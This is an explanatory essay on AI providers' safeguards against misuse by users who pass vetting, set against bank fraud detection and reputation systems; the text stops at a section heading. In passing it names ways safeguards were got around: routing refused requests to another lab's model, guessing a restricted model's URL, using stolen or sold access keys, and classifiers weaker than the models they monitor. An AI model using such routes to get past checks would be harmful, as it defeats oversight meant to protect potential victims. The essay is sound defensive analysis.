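### Telling other companies

Companies have good reason to warn each other about banned users, because those users can often move to a competitor. The operator of the biology platform had a system that automatically used another company's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic shared its findings with affected AI labs and government authorities. In the Kenyan marketer's case, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic. Companies also publish warnings, such as Google's 2026 threat tracker on attempts to copy AI models.

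The legal basis for sharing depends on what companies share and with whom. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets covered providers give a user's messages to the authorities without a warrant if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it. This emergency rule doesn't cover sending a competitor a list of suspicious customers. In the European Union, companies that exchange personal data need a legal ground under the General Data Protection Regulation. One possible ground is "legitimate interests", which requires companies to weigh their reasons against the person's rights. The regulation recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but that doesn't justify every shared list.

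The main objection to a shared blacklist is that it would spread mistakes. Suppose five companies each ban 1,000 different people, 50 of them wrongly. Those 250 people each lose one service if the companies act separately, but all five if the companies copy each other's bans. The copied bans may also look like independent confirmation, although they all rest on the first company's evidence.

A shared list of banned users that left out the reasons for the bans would also hide important differences. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a researcher who had used Claude to design molecules based on animal venoms. It said the ban was for evading its regional restrictions, and it doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. Yet the researcher could appear on the list next to a member of a ransomware gang. If a company lifted a ban after a user's role changed, the others might never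 find out and could keep treating that user as banned.

It is safer for AI companies to share evidence about an account than to share verdicts. After OpenAI's tip, for example, Anthropic investigated the Kenyan activity itself before removing the account. Technical clues also need to be checked before a company acts on them. Anthropic found that two Chinese surveillance operations had used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. That is a useful lead, but many unrelated customers can share an exit point, so blocking everyone who used it could punish people whose only connection to the operations was their VPN.

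## Does verifying a user's identity or profession settle the matter?

Banning users after they cause harm is slow, and a new account has no history to judge. A provider can instead check who a user is before answering sensitive requests. Wybitul (2025) argues for this approach in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*.

The harm of some requests depends on who is asking and why. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. A safety system can guess the context from the prompt and the earlier chat, but the user may have invented it. Identity documents, institutional affiliations and government certificates are much harder to fake. Wybitul concludes that providers should refuse such requests by default and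 answer only users who have the right credentials.

The weak step in the argument is inferring a request's context from the user's credentials, because Wybitul's own definition of context includes the request's purpose. A passport shows who is asking and a biosafety certificate shows what training they have, but a certified biologist could ask the same question for a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

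### How access controls would work

Experts in each field would divide its knowledge into categories by risk and choose a credential for each. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, anyone could get basic knowledge, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR would require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certification. As the model wrote an answer, the system would identify the category and check the user's credentials. It would refuse a user who lacked the required credential and explain how to get access. If the category was unclear, the system could log the exchange more closely and review the answer before sending it.

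Requiring a credential for all questions on a restricted subject, even those that look harmless, would make it harder to assemble something dangerous from mild questions.

The system also has to recognise the categories reliably. An external classifier is the most practical option, but it is sometimes less capable than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit that gap. Wybitul also suggests training a model so that its knowledge of virology, for example, is stored in a separate module. The system would check the user's credentials whenever that module became active, and an attacker who kept it inactive would lose access to that knowledge.

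Wybitul did not build or test any of this, but the paper estimates that requiring verification for every query about pathogens would add friction to 0.85% of all queries. That share is small, but most of the burden would fall on biologists.

Wybitul also argues that verification is a clear improvement if a provider asks for it only where it would otherwise refuse, because honest users get a new option and strict requirements can deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. But that assumes few harmful users have credentials. Suppose that, among the 10,000 login requests, 6,000 of the 9,900 honest ones and 20 of the 100 harmful ones come from people who can pass the check. A provider that used to refuse everyone would now answer 6,000 honest requests and 20 harmful ones, which is worthwhile if a harmful one does less than 300 times as much harm as an honest one does good. Without a check,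 answering everyone would be worthwhile only if that ratio were below 99. The check is therefore useful, but it doesn't stop the 20 harmful requests from people with real credentials.

### The programmes in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted access programmes for cybersecurity. OpenAI's is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced the programme's two levels in August. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) announced three tiers for Anthropic's programme in October.

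| Level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | For individuals, an identity check and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Identity or business verification |
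| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Evidence of professional testing, background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review with the US government |

For individuals in Daybreak, OpenAI turns off password logins and codes sent by email or text message. They sign in with a hardware key or a similar method that works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. Approved users also have to switch Daybreak on, and they get the standard safeguards until they do.

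Anthropic checks identities through a company called Persona. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, the check requires an original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept employee badges, so evidence of a profession has to come separately. A firm that wants Red Team Access can submit a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent document such as a client reference.

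The levels differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples from before the Blue and Red levels existed. In the first, GPT-5.5 refused by default to write an exploit for a published flaw but wrote one for an approved user. In the second, it refused even the approved user's request to try the exploit on a live website, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for the attack and tested it on a local copy of the flaw. The user named the website but didn't mention its owner's permission, so the user's approved status was the only visible reason to help.

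In August OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only under Red, completed 95%. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% under Blue and 1.5% with standard safeguards, so Blue makes little difference to the riskiest work. In November Blue did not change Astra's safeguards either, although OpenAI said it was working to extend reduced refusals on that model to Blue customers.

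Some work stays off limits even for vetted users. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) in every tier, along with any request that states a malicious intent. In May OpenAI said its safeguards would still block approved users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. These rules can be hard to enforce because a login request may be part of a theft, and few malicious users will state their intent.

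Access for biologists is less developed. OpenAI asks them for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions with OpenAI service agreements. In August Anthropic was still limiting biologists and chemists to its Opus-class models because Fable blocked professional biology. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that Anthropic planned trusted access for vetted researchers.

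A purpose can fit an institution's mission and still be harmful. The chikungunya project might have suited the military institute where the researchers planned to do it. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that Anthropic doesn't know whether the researchers it cut off this year were trying to develop a deadly pathogen, and proof that they were real biologists would not have answered that question.

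### The same credentials in March and June

Verification works best against people who could never pass it. In the login example, passing the check lowers the chance that a session is harmful from 1% to 0.33%. After that, it provides no evidence about which of a user's sessions are harmful. A tester who does honest work in March and attacks a victim in June has the same passport, job and certificates both times, so the check has a likelihood ratio of 1 for distinguishing the two sessions.

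The incident responders in the BlackCat case worked at real security firms. A background check in 2023 could not have found the charges against them, which a grand jury brought in 2025. If a vetted professional like Goldberg had used an AI system for the attacks, the vetting might have helped him, because the system would have refused him less often than an anonymous criminal. A patient fraudster could also earn a certificate and take a security job to get access.

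The login rules that come with verification protect better against an account changing hands, because a stolen password isn't enough to get in. But an owner who sells access can hand over the hardware key.

OpenAI acknowledges that knowing a user's identity isn't enough. It says that expanding access responsibly requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An ID check helps only to establish who is using the model.

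### Repeating the checks and narrowing the approval

A provider could repeat the checks. If it did so once a year and people left their jobs at random times, a former employee would keep access for six months on average. Requiring company-domain accounts, as Anthropic does for Red Team Access, can cut off former employees sooner, because employers usually close an account when someone leaves. But neither measure catches an employee who stays in the job and starts attacking strangers.

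Tying access to a particular job is more promising, because it produces evidence about the session itself. A penetration tester could register the client, servers, permitted actions and dates, and the system would block anything outside those limits. This could catch a tester who continues after the contract ends, or a freelancer who moves from a client's server to a victim's.

Suppose that 1% of sessions are harmful, and that 95% of honest sessions but only 5% of harmful ones stay within the registered scope. A session that leaves the scope then has a 16% chance of being harmful, compared with about 0.05% for one that stays inside. Among 10,000 sessions, 95 harmful ones would leave the scope, but so would 495 honest ones, perhaps because a client added a server and nobody updated the list. A step-up check would therefore be a better response than a ban.

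The current programmes do only part of this. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that approval applies to a particular person or service, project, model and product. A "project" here is a division of the customer's account, not a job for a client. OpenAI leaves customers to set the scope of each job, check an AI agent's proposed actions against it, and pause ambiguous ones for human approval. This is a good control against a criminal employee at an honest firm, but not against a criminal customer.

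OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help when an agent strays from its instructions, but not when a researcher sets the scope dishonestly. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, but the applicants themselves give this confirmation.

A provider could instead ask the server's owner for confirmation, for instance by having them place a code on the server, much as companies that issue website certificates check who controls a domain. An attacker who had already broken in could place the code too, so for the riskiest work the provider might need to call a known contact at the client.

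A registered scope also can't stop users from applying an answer elsewhere. An exploit written for a client's server may work on any server with the same flaw, and a biologist can take an explanation of a virus to another laboratory. Scoping is therefore most useful when an AI agent carries out the work itself and the provider can see its target.

Limits on each task reduce the damage when these checks fail. A provider might allow 50 login checks on a client's domain and ask for confirmation before any more. That limit could slow down a company that needs to check thousands of logins overnight after a large breach. Time limits on credentials are less of a burden. Anthropic requires API keys for Defense Access to expire within seven days. Under that rule, the attacker who used one stolen key for about three weeks would have needed at least two more.

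### Logging and accountability

Vetted users get fewer refusals, so a provider depends more on its record of what they do. By default, Anthropic's programme requires data retention for all users and human review of automated safety flags. But an organisation with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally with zero data retention. OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention in Daybreak approval, but customers can arrange it separately. If they do, the users with the most permissive access may leave the least evidence of a role shift.

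Logging also works better if the provider can tell colleagues apart. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its cyber models when its systems detect suspicious activity through the API. If the customer has given each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access because of one tester's misuse.

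Verification may also deter people, because they know the provider can name them. Wybitul sees this as a main purpose of ordinary identity checks, along with helping investigators after an incident. OpenAI adds legal attestations. But deterrence depends on the chance of being caught. If an attack would earn a tester $300,000 and the tester would pay $3 million to avoid the punishment, the attack makes financial sense unless the chance of being caught is above 10%. Goldberg and his co-conspirators went ahead even though their employers knew who they were. A thief using someone else's account has even less to fear, because investigators will find the victim's name first.

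### No known attack by a vetted user

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an approved member of either programme using it for an attack, or of a criminal doing so through a member's stolen account. The nearest case involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on a private Discord channel got in on launch day by guessing the model's web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. An insider's access helped the group bypass the vetting that customers had to pass.

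Anthropic also says that only one misuse case in its September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it concerned copying a model's abilities. This is only weak evidence that vetting works, because misuse can take years to discover. Daybreak's current levels date from August and Anthropic's tiers from October, but the employers in the BlackCat case took roughly two years to learn of the attacks. The companies may also know of cases they haven't published.

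Criminals want access to other people's AI accounts. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for usage he never authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million. A vetted account would probably be worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one, which is a good reason for the strict login rules.

### Who gets left out

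Some independent researchers get verified quickly. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes getting Anthropic's approval a few days after registering. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, recounts being blocked mid-session and going through the application the same day. Both applied before Anthropic introduced its three tiers. Individuals can now apply only for the lowest level at either company, so freelance penetration testers can't get the access designed for their work. A one-person firm might still qualify for Anthropic's middle tier if, for example, it was recently credited with finding a flaw.

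Other people lack acceptable documents. Anthropic rejects digital IDs and temporary paper ones, which could exclude a refugee or somebody waiting for a replacement licence. Wybitul notes a similar problem with professional certificates that don't exist in every country, and suggests manually approving the affected users in the meantime.

Governments can also override a company's vetting. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to disable all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department then let the company restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) objects more broadly that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

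OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. This helps defenders who can't afford the tools, but not those who can't pass the checks. Wybitul argues that people without credentials lose nothing if the provider would have refused them anyway. That is right as long as the default safeguards stay the same. But once professionals have separate access, a provider can tighten those defaults with less disruption to legitimate work, and unverified users may lose help they used to get. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models now block most cyber work.

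Verification also ends anonymity by linking a person's legal name to sensitive requests. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID images, that Anthropic doesn't copy them, and that neither company may use them for marketing. These limits help, but users still have to trust Persona's security. In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 accessible Persona files on a server authorised for US government use, according to Fortune (2026). The files showed that Persona can run 269 checks, including searches for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage. The discovery doesn't show that Claude users' documents leaked or that Anthropic uses all those checks. But someone who investigates a government's spyware might reasonably refuse the risk, and would then have to work under the standard safeguards or use another developer's model.

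## What does fraud detection show about honest customers who turn?

Banks check the identity of nearly everyone who opens an account, but some of those customers later commit fraud. Lenders and card companies have worked for decades on this problem, which is close to the one AI providers face. Customers also complain to them when money goes missing, and AI providers mostly lack such complaints.

### Borrowers, thieves and mules

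In bust-out fraud, someone opens a credit account and pays every bill on time until the lender raises the limit. The borrower then spends up to the limit and disappears. The good payment record is real, but the borrower built it in order to abuse it.

Bust-outs are hard to count because they look like defaults caused by bad luck. Experian's *How First-Party Fraud is Hiding in Banks’ Credit Losses*, from a company that sells credit data and fraud tools, explains that lenders often record the unpaid balances of customers who never intended to repay as ordinary bad debts. An honest borrower who loses a job can also leave a record of years of payments followed by a default. No official body appears to publish a total for bust-outs.

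Account takeover is easier to count, since the rightful owner usually notices. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports 82,030 card account takeovers in 2025, 10% fewer than in 2024, with losses of £37.8 million. But *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) from Cifas, a British non-profit that runs a shared fraud database, reports more than 78,000 takeovers in 2025, up 6%. The trends differ because UK Finance's figure covers only cards, while mobile phone products made up the largest group of takeovers in the Cifas database.

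American figures differ far more. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) puts the FBI's total for reported takeover losses in 2025 at $359.7 million. Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline but the risks are growing* cites the research firm Javelin's estimate that 6 million Americans were takeover victims that year. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) says the bureau now receives almost 3,000 complaints a day about all types of internet crime, or about 1.1 million a year. If Javelin is roughly right, most takeover victims never told the FBI, though many presumably told their bank.

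Money mules come closest to honest customers who turn. A mule lets criminals move stolen money through an account that may have received wages and paid rent for years. *Following the Fraud*, a study of known mules by the think tank RUSI, based on Lloyds Bank transactions, explains that scam victims often pay straight into a mule's account. Cifas members recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, according to its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). Some of that rise may reflect better reporting, which Cifas gives as one reason for the growth in cases during 2025.

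Criminals recruit mules with fake jobs and "business opportunities", or by overpaying someone who is selling an item online and asking for the difference back. Some mules know what they are doing, while others think they have found work or are returning a buyer's accidental overpayment. A bank that sees stolen money pass through an account can tell that the account's use has changed, but not whether its owner meant any harm. Goldberg was allegedly in debt when a co-conspirator recruited him, which is a similar case but a more culpable one.

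### What a spending history adds

A £400 online purchase may be routine for one cardholder and suspicious for another who has only bought groceries. Banks therefore keep a profile of each account, with summary figures such as average spending or the number of purchases in the past day. *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (2020) explains that a traditional model without profiles can analyse only the current transaction.

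Whitrow, Hand and Juszczak (2009), in *Transaction aggregation as a strategy for credit card fraud detection*, used an account's history by adding up its payments over a period and scoring the totals, instead of scoring each payment separately. On real card data, this worked better in many cases but not all, and the length of the period made a large difference.

The best period for totalling spending depends on the pattern of fraud. Suppose a cardholder spends £30 a day, and a thief with the card details makes ten £30 purchases in one day. Each purchase is a normal size, but the day's total is £300, ten times the usual amount. Over 7 days the total is £480, or 2.3 times the usual amount, and over 30 days it is £1,170, only 1.3 times. A short period is therefore better at catching a sudden burst. If the thief instead spends an extra £10 every day, a longer period works better, because the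 cardholder's days of high and low spending average out and leave the steady increase visible.

Bolton and Hand, two statisticians who reviewed fraud detection in 2002, developed break-point analysis, which compares an account's latest transactions with its earlier ones. It needs no examples of past fraud, so it can catch new methods of stealing. But it also raises an alarm when an honest customer moves house, and it may raise a great many false alarms in December, when holiday shopping changes how people spend.

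Peer-group analysis helps avoid mistaking a seasonal rise in spending, such as in December, for fraud. *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis* (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2017) describes finding, for each account, a group of others that have behaved similarly, and then watching for accounts that stop behaving like their group. An account whose spending rises at Christmas doesn't stand out if the rest of its group is spending more too. An AI provider could make the same comparison when researchers publish a serious new software flaw. Thousands of security testers would start asking about it in the same week, which would look suspicious if the provider compared each tester only with their own history, and not with the group.

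Adding up payments discards their order, however. A £1 purchase followed by a £900 one may be a thief checking that a card works, while the reverse order is probably ordinary shopping. Sequence models process payments in order and learn such patterns themselves. *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* reports that one saved millions of dollars in fraud and computing resources. The models it was compared with already used profiles, so the savings show the value of using history better, not of having it at all.

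Published measurements of these gains are scarce, and many are old. Bolton and Hand gave two reasons for this in 2002. A detailed public description of a detection method also shows criminals how to avoid it, and companies keep their data to themselves. One of the few recent results comes from UK Finance, which worked with a major online platform to see whether shared intelligence could improve advert screening. It reports that detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30%, but UK Finance doesn't say how many honest adverts the platform also flagged.

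Spending profiles work partly because a thief buys whatever is easy to resell, which differs from what the account's owner usually buys. A profile of an AI account could help in the same way when someone uses a firm's stolen key to write phishing emails and the firm has only ever used it to summarise contracts. It would help much less with a penetration tester who turns to crime but keeps asking for the same kind of work.

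Thieves can also change an account little by little, switching off alerts and altering its details, as Cifas describes. A detector that compares this week with last week may miss the change because each week's difference is too small. Comparing this week with last year would show the change more clearly, but would also pick up promotions and job changes in between.

### When the truth arrives late

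A fraud detector is trained on past cases labelled as fraudulent or honest, and those labels can take a long time to arrive. A cardholder may spot a strange payment within days, but UK Finance notes that victims of romance and investment scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened. Many of the cases banks logged in 2025 therefore probably began before then.

Until a victim complains, a fraudulent payment looks like an honest one in the bank's records. Suppose criminals commit 1,000 frauds with a new technique in May, and victims have reported 400 of them by the end of June. If the bank trains its detector at that point and treats every unreported payment as honest, the detector will learn from 600 frauds labelled as honest. Waiting a year would give more accurate labels, but by then the criminals may have switched to another technique.

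Fraudsters do change their methods. In 2020, more than half of British losses from authorised payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money themselves, came from scams that redirected a payment meant for someone legitimate, such as a solicitor. By 2025 that share had fallen to just under a quarter, as losses shifted to scams in which the victim pays the intended person, who turns out to be a fraudster. A detector trained only on the scams of 2020 would be checking for the wrong kind of scam much of the time.

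Investigators can provide faster labels, often by phoning the customer, but they only check payments the detector flags. If the detector misses a new kind of fraud, their labels contain no examples of it, and the bank has to wait for complaints. A detector trained only on investigators' verdicts could therefore become very good at recognising the frauds it already catches while still missing new kinds.

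Some labels may also be permanently wrong. If a lender records a bust-out as an ordinary bad debt, no later complaint will correct the label, because the lender is the only victim. Bolton and Hand warned that statistical analysis alone can rarely establish that fraud has occurred, though it can show that an account deserves a closer look.

### Sellers who spend their reputation

Online marketplaces offer a different kind of evidence, because strangers publicly rate each other after each deal. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) compiled the histories of a panel of eBay sellers to track each one over time.

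Sellers' sales grew by 5% a week before their first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Later negative ratings had much less effect on sales, but they arrived 25% more quickly than the first.

That faster arrival has at least two possible explanations. Sellers may take less care once they no longer have a spotless record to protect. Or buyers may find it easier to complain about a seller others have already criticised, in which case the seller's conduct may not have changed. The difference matters to an AI provider that treats flagged accounts more strictly, because reviewers who know about a first flag may be more willing to confirm a second.

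Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average. This would fit sellers who decide to quit and then exploit their reputation by taking money for goods they never send, but also honest sellers whose businesses are failing and whose parcels go out late. In either case, an account is riskier than its average just before the seller leaves, but the marketplace can identify that period only afterward.

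### Users who alternate

An average over all past deals hides such a change. Suppose a seller completes 95 honest deals and then cheats in the next five. The average over all 100 deals is 0.95, which still looks excellent, while the average over the last ten is 0.5. Counting only the last ten deals reveals the problem quickly, but it also lets the seller clear the record with ten honest deals, and a single honest mistake would lower the score by 0.1.

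Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard*, designed a score that combines the two approaches. They wanted it to withstand users who build a reputation, exploit it, and then build it again:

trust = α × current conduct + β × past conduct + γ × (current conduct − past conduct)

The last term responds to changes in conduct. Its weight γ is larger when conduct worsens than when it improves, so trust falls faster than it recovers.

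In one simulation by Srivatsa and colleagues, α was 0.2, β was 0.8, and γ was 0.2 for falls and 0.05 for rises. If we split the seller's 100 deals into ten groups of ten, current conduct is 0.5 and past conduct is 1, so trust is 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.8. That is lower than the plain average but still rather generous to someone who has just cheated five buyers in a row. Srivatsa and colleagues suggest giving falls a larger weight than β, and a weight of 1 would reduce the seller's trust to 0.4.

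Ten more honest deals would raise the score back to about 0.96 under either setting, if the system weights all earlier groups equally. Even a pessimistic version, which gives bad periods in the history extra weight, would raise it to about 0.93. So the formula responds well to a sudden turn, but with these weights, a seller who keeps alternating quickly regains a high score.

The length of the system's memory therefore matters. Srivatsa and colleagues measured how much good behaviour a cheat has to put in without getting credit, calculated as the amount by which the user's conduct, over time, exceeds the trust the user receives for it. With a plain average, this amount was close to zero. They then simulated cheats who switched between good and bad conduct every 10 periods. Extending the system's memory from 5 periods to 10 raised the amount by about 60%, and extending it to 15, longer than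 the cheats' cycle, tripled it again.

A cheat who knows the length of a system's memory can adjust to it. If the system counts only the last five periods, the most efficient plan is to switch between honest behavior and cheating every five periods. An AI company that announced exactly when it stops counting old violations would give alternating users the same information, although honest users would also like to know it.

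A system can track long-term conduct without keeping a complete record. Srivatsa and colleagues propose "fading memories", which keep recent conduct in detail and summarise older conduct over increasingly long stretches, so that eight numbers can cover 256 periods. In their simulation, a system with a simple 10-period memory treated a user as fully trustworthy again after 10 good periods, despite 100 bad periods before them.

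Late verdicts weaken every version. When disputes took 10% of the length of the system's memory to resolve, the cost of cheating fell by 15%, and at 30% it fell by about a third. If the verdict never arrives, as will often happen with AI misuse, the score doesn't fall and the user faces no penalty. All of these results come from simulations in which the cheats followed a few fixed patterns, so they are better evidence of how the formula works than of how criminals behave.

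### The price of a fresh name

A bad reputation has no effect on someone who can shed it by registering again. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed this problem with a repeated game. In each round, players meet at random in pairs and can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. A fixed share of players leaves after each round, and newcomers replace them.

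If people can't change names, nearly everyone cooperates, because players can punish whoever cheated in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can escape punishment by coming back as a newcomer, and the other players have to decide how to treat newcomers in general.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it until they become established themselves. Anyone who starts again under a new name has to go through this again. If 10% of players leave in each round, established players need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, and the group loses about 5% of the value of full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do substantially better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, even though it seems wasteful to mistreat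 people who have done nothing wrong.

A more generous arrangement is for everybody to trust newcomers as long as nobody has ever cheated. This works perfectly until someone cheats by mistake, and then all cooperation ends.

For an AI provider, dues might mean lower usage limits or stricter filters for new accounts. This could help in cases like the one Anthropic reported, where an organisation used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. The organisation would face these restrictions on every new account, but so would honest new users.

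But dues deter cheating only when they exceed what the cheat gains. In the game, a cheat gains one extra point per round, so small dues are enough. Someone who breaks into a company and extorts a million dollars would readily accept a month of restricted access first. Bust-out fraud works for the same reason, because the fraudster pays only a few hundred pounds in interest and fees to get a £10,000 credit limit. A provider that gives users more freedom as their record grows should therefore ask how much the extra freedom would be worth to a criminal and how little it would take to earn it.

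An entry fee is simpler than dues, but Friedman and Resnick point out that it shuts out poorer people while richer ones can pay and misbehave. They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers". An intermediary checks a person's identity and certifies one pseudonym for them on a given service. Encryption keeps the intermediary from learning the pseudonym, and the service never learns the person's name. A ban would then follow the person, and someone investigating a government's spyware could use an AI system without giving the company a passport.

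This would deal with users who return after a ban, but like other identity checks it wouldn't reveal a role shift. People can also sell identifiers. In a Cifas survey published in May 2026, 13% of employees said that in the past year they had sold their company login details to a former colleague or knew someone who had. That figure includes people who only know a seller, so the share who have sold a login themselves must be smaller, but the practice doesn't seem to be rare.

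### Asking the customer to confirm

Banks can respond to a suspicious payment with a step-up check, such as a one-time passcode sent to the customer's phone, instead of approving or declining it outright.

Suppose that 500 of a million card payments are fraudulent, and a detector flags 70% of the fraudulent ones and 0.5% of the honest ones. It flags 350 frauds and about 5,000 honest payments. Declining every flagged payment would turn away about 14 honest customers for every fraud stopped. If the bank sends a passcode instead, and 95% of the honest customers but only 20% of the thieves enter it correctly, the bank stops 280 frauds rather than 350 and turns away about 250 honest customers rather than 5,000.

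Real thieves have become good at getting past this check. UK Finance reports that they trick customers into revealing passcodes, then use them to buy things or add the card to a digital wallet. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card and receives the codes directly. Unauthorised SIM swaps in the Cifas database rose 402% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

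The checks still seem to do some good. The average loss per case of British card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, and UK Finance partly credits passcodes and stronger authentication. However, the number of cases roughly doubled, from 1.8 million in 2016 to 3.8 million in 2025, so total losses hardly changed. People also spend much more by card than they used to, so fraud fell by about a third relative to spending. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the checks, but criminals do appear to have switched to more frequent, smaller thefts. AI providers would probably see a similar shift if they demanded extra proof only for large or obviously risky jobs.

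It is harder to establish how often banks and shops wrongly decline payments. American Banker's *Adyen says friendly fraud, AI pose threats* reports the payments company Adyen's finding that 50% of merchants have turned away legitimate customers this way. This shows that the problem is widespread, but the share of payments that merchants wrongly decline would be far lower.

A step-up check works against account takeover because the bank asks the rightful owner, who wants the fraud stopped. It does little against an owner who has turned to fraud, because a willing money mule will truthfully answer yes when the bank asks "was this you?"

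When someone in Britain sets up a bank payment, a service called confirmation of payee checks whether the name matches the account. UK Finance says this and similar warnings may help catch scams that redirect a payment, and losses from several of those scams fell in 2025 to their lowest since at least 2021. Confirmation of payee can't help when the name is correct and the person behind it is a fraudster. Losses from those scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Checking an AI user's passport has the same weakness, because it can confirm who the user is without showing what they intend to do.

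### What AI providers can borrow

The banks' methods apply best to stolen AI accounts, because the thief's habits usually differ from the owner's and the provider can ask the owner to confirm unusual activity through a device the thief doesn't have. A thief who has only an API key should fail that check. But an automated service can't answer a text message, so the provider would need a person it can reach at any hour.

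Banks have three advantages over AI companies in dealing with customers who turn. The first is that they learn about a large share of their mistakes. UK Finance reports that its members stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal through unauthorised payments. It can calculate this because the victims of the other 30p noticed and complained. The figure leaves out thefts that nobody noticed, but no AI company could produce even a rough equivalent for dual-use requests. The owner of a hacked server doesn't know which AI system helped the attacker, if any did, and so has no reason to complain to the provider.

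Banks can also estimate the cost of each error. Suppose that wrongly declining a £100 purchase costs a bank £2 in lost fees and goodwill, and that approving a fraudulent one costs it the full £100. Under the threshold rule, the bank should decline when the chance of fraud is above about 2%. But an AI provider asked to check a login can't tell whether a mistake would cost $50 or $50 million.

Banks can also make up for some of their errors. They refund almost all victims of unauthorised card fraud, and in 2025 British victims of authorised fraud got back £354 million of the £576 million they had lost. The criminals usually keep the money, as UK Finance points out, so a refund moves the loss to the bank without undoing the crime. But because banks can refund customers, it is reasonable for them to let a doubtful payment through and investigate afterwards. An AI provider has no similar remedy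 once it has supplied an exploit, so it has to decide on the riskiest requests before answering them.

AI providers could still try to collect better labels. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions would reveal some of what their monitors miss, but if 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, staff would have to read about 10,000 to find one, and they might not recognise it. Asking the owners of the servers would settle more cases, but it would also tell them which AI system a tester had used and for what, and the tester's contract may not allow that disclosure.

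It might be less intrusive to check whether anybody replaces the leaked passwords that turn out to work. The company that issued a password can see whether it is still active a week later, and could in principle tell the AI provider without revealing anything else about the client. Some honest companies would fail this test because they take months to replace a password. As with a missed loan payment, the provider would need to find out why the password was still active before treating it as evidence that a customer had turned.

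## What does content moderation show about repeat and one-time offenders?

Social media companies and news sites also have to guess whether someone who has broken the rules will do it again. Their advantage over AI providers is that a moderator can read the offending post. Research on comment sections has found that a user's first few posts predict fairly well whether moderators will eventually ban that user, but also that much of the bad behaviour comes from ordinary people who are in a bad mood or a bad-tempered discussion.

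### Predicting a ban from the first posts

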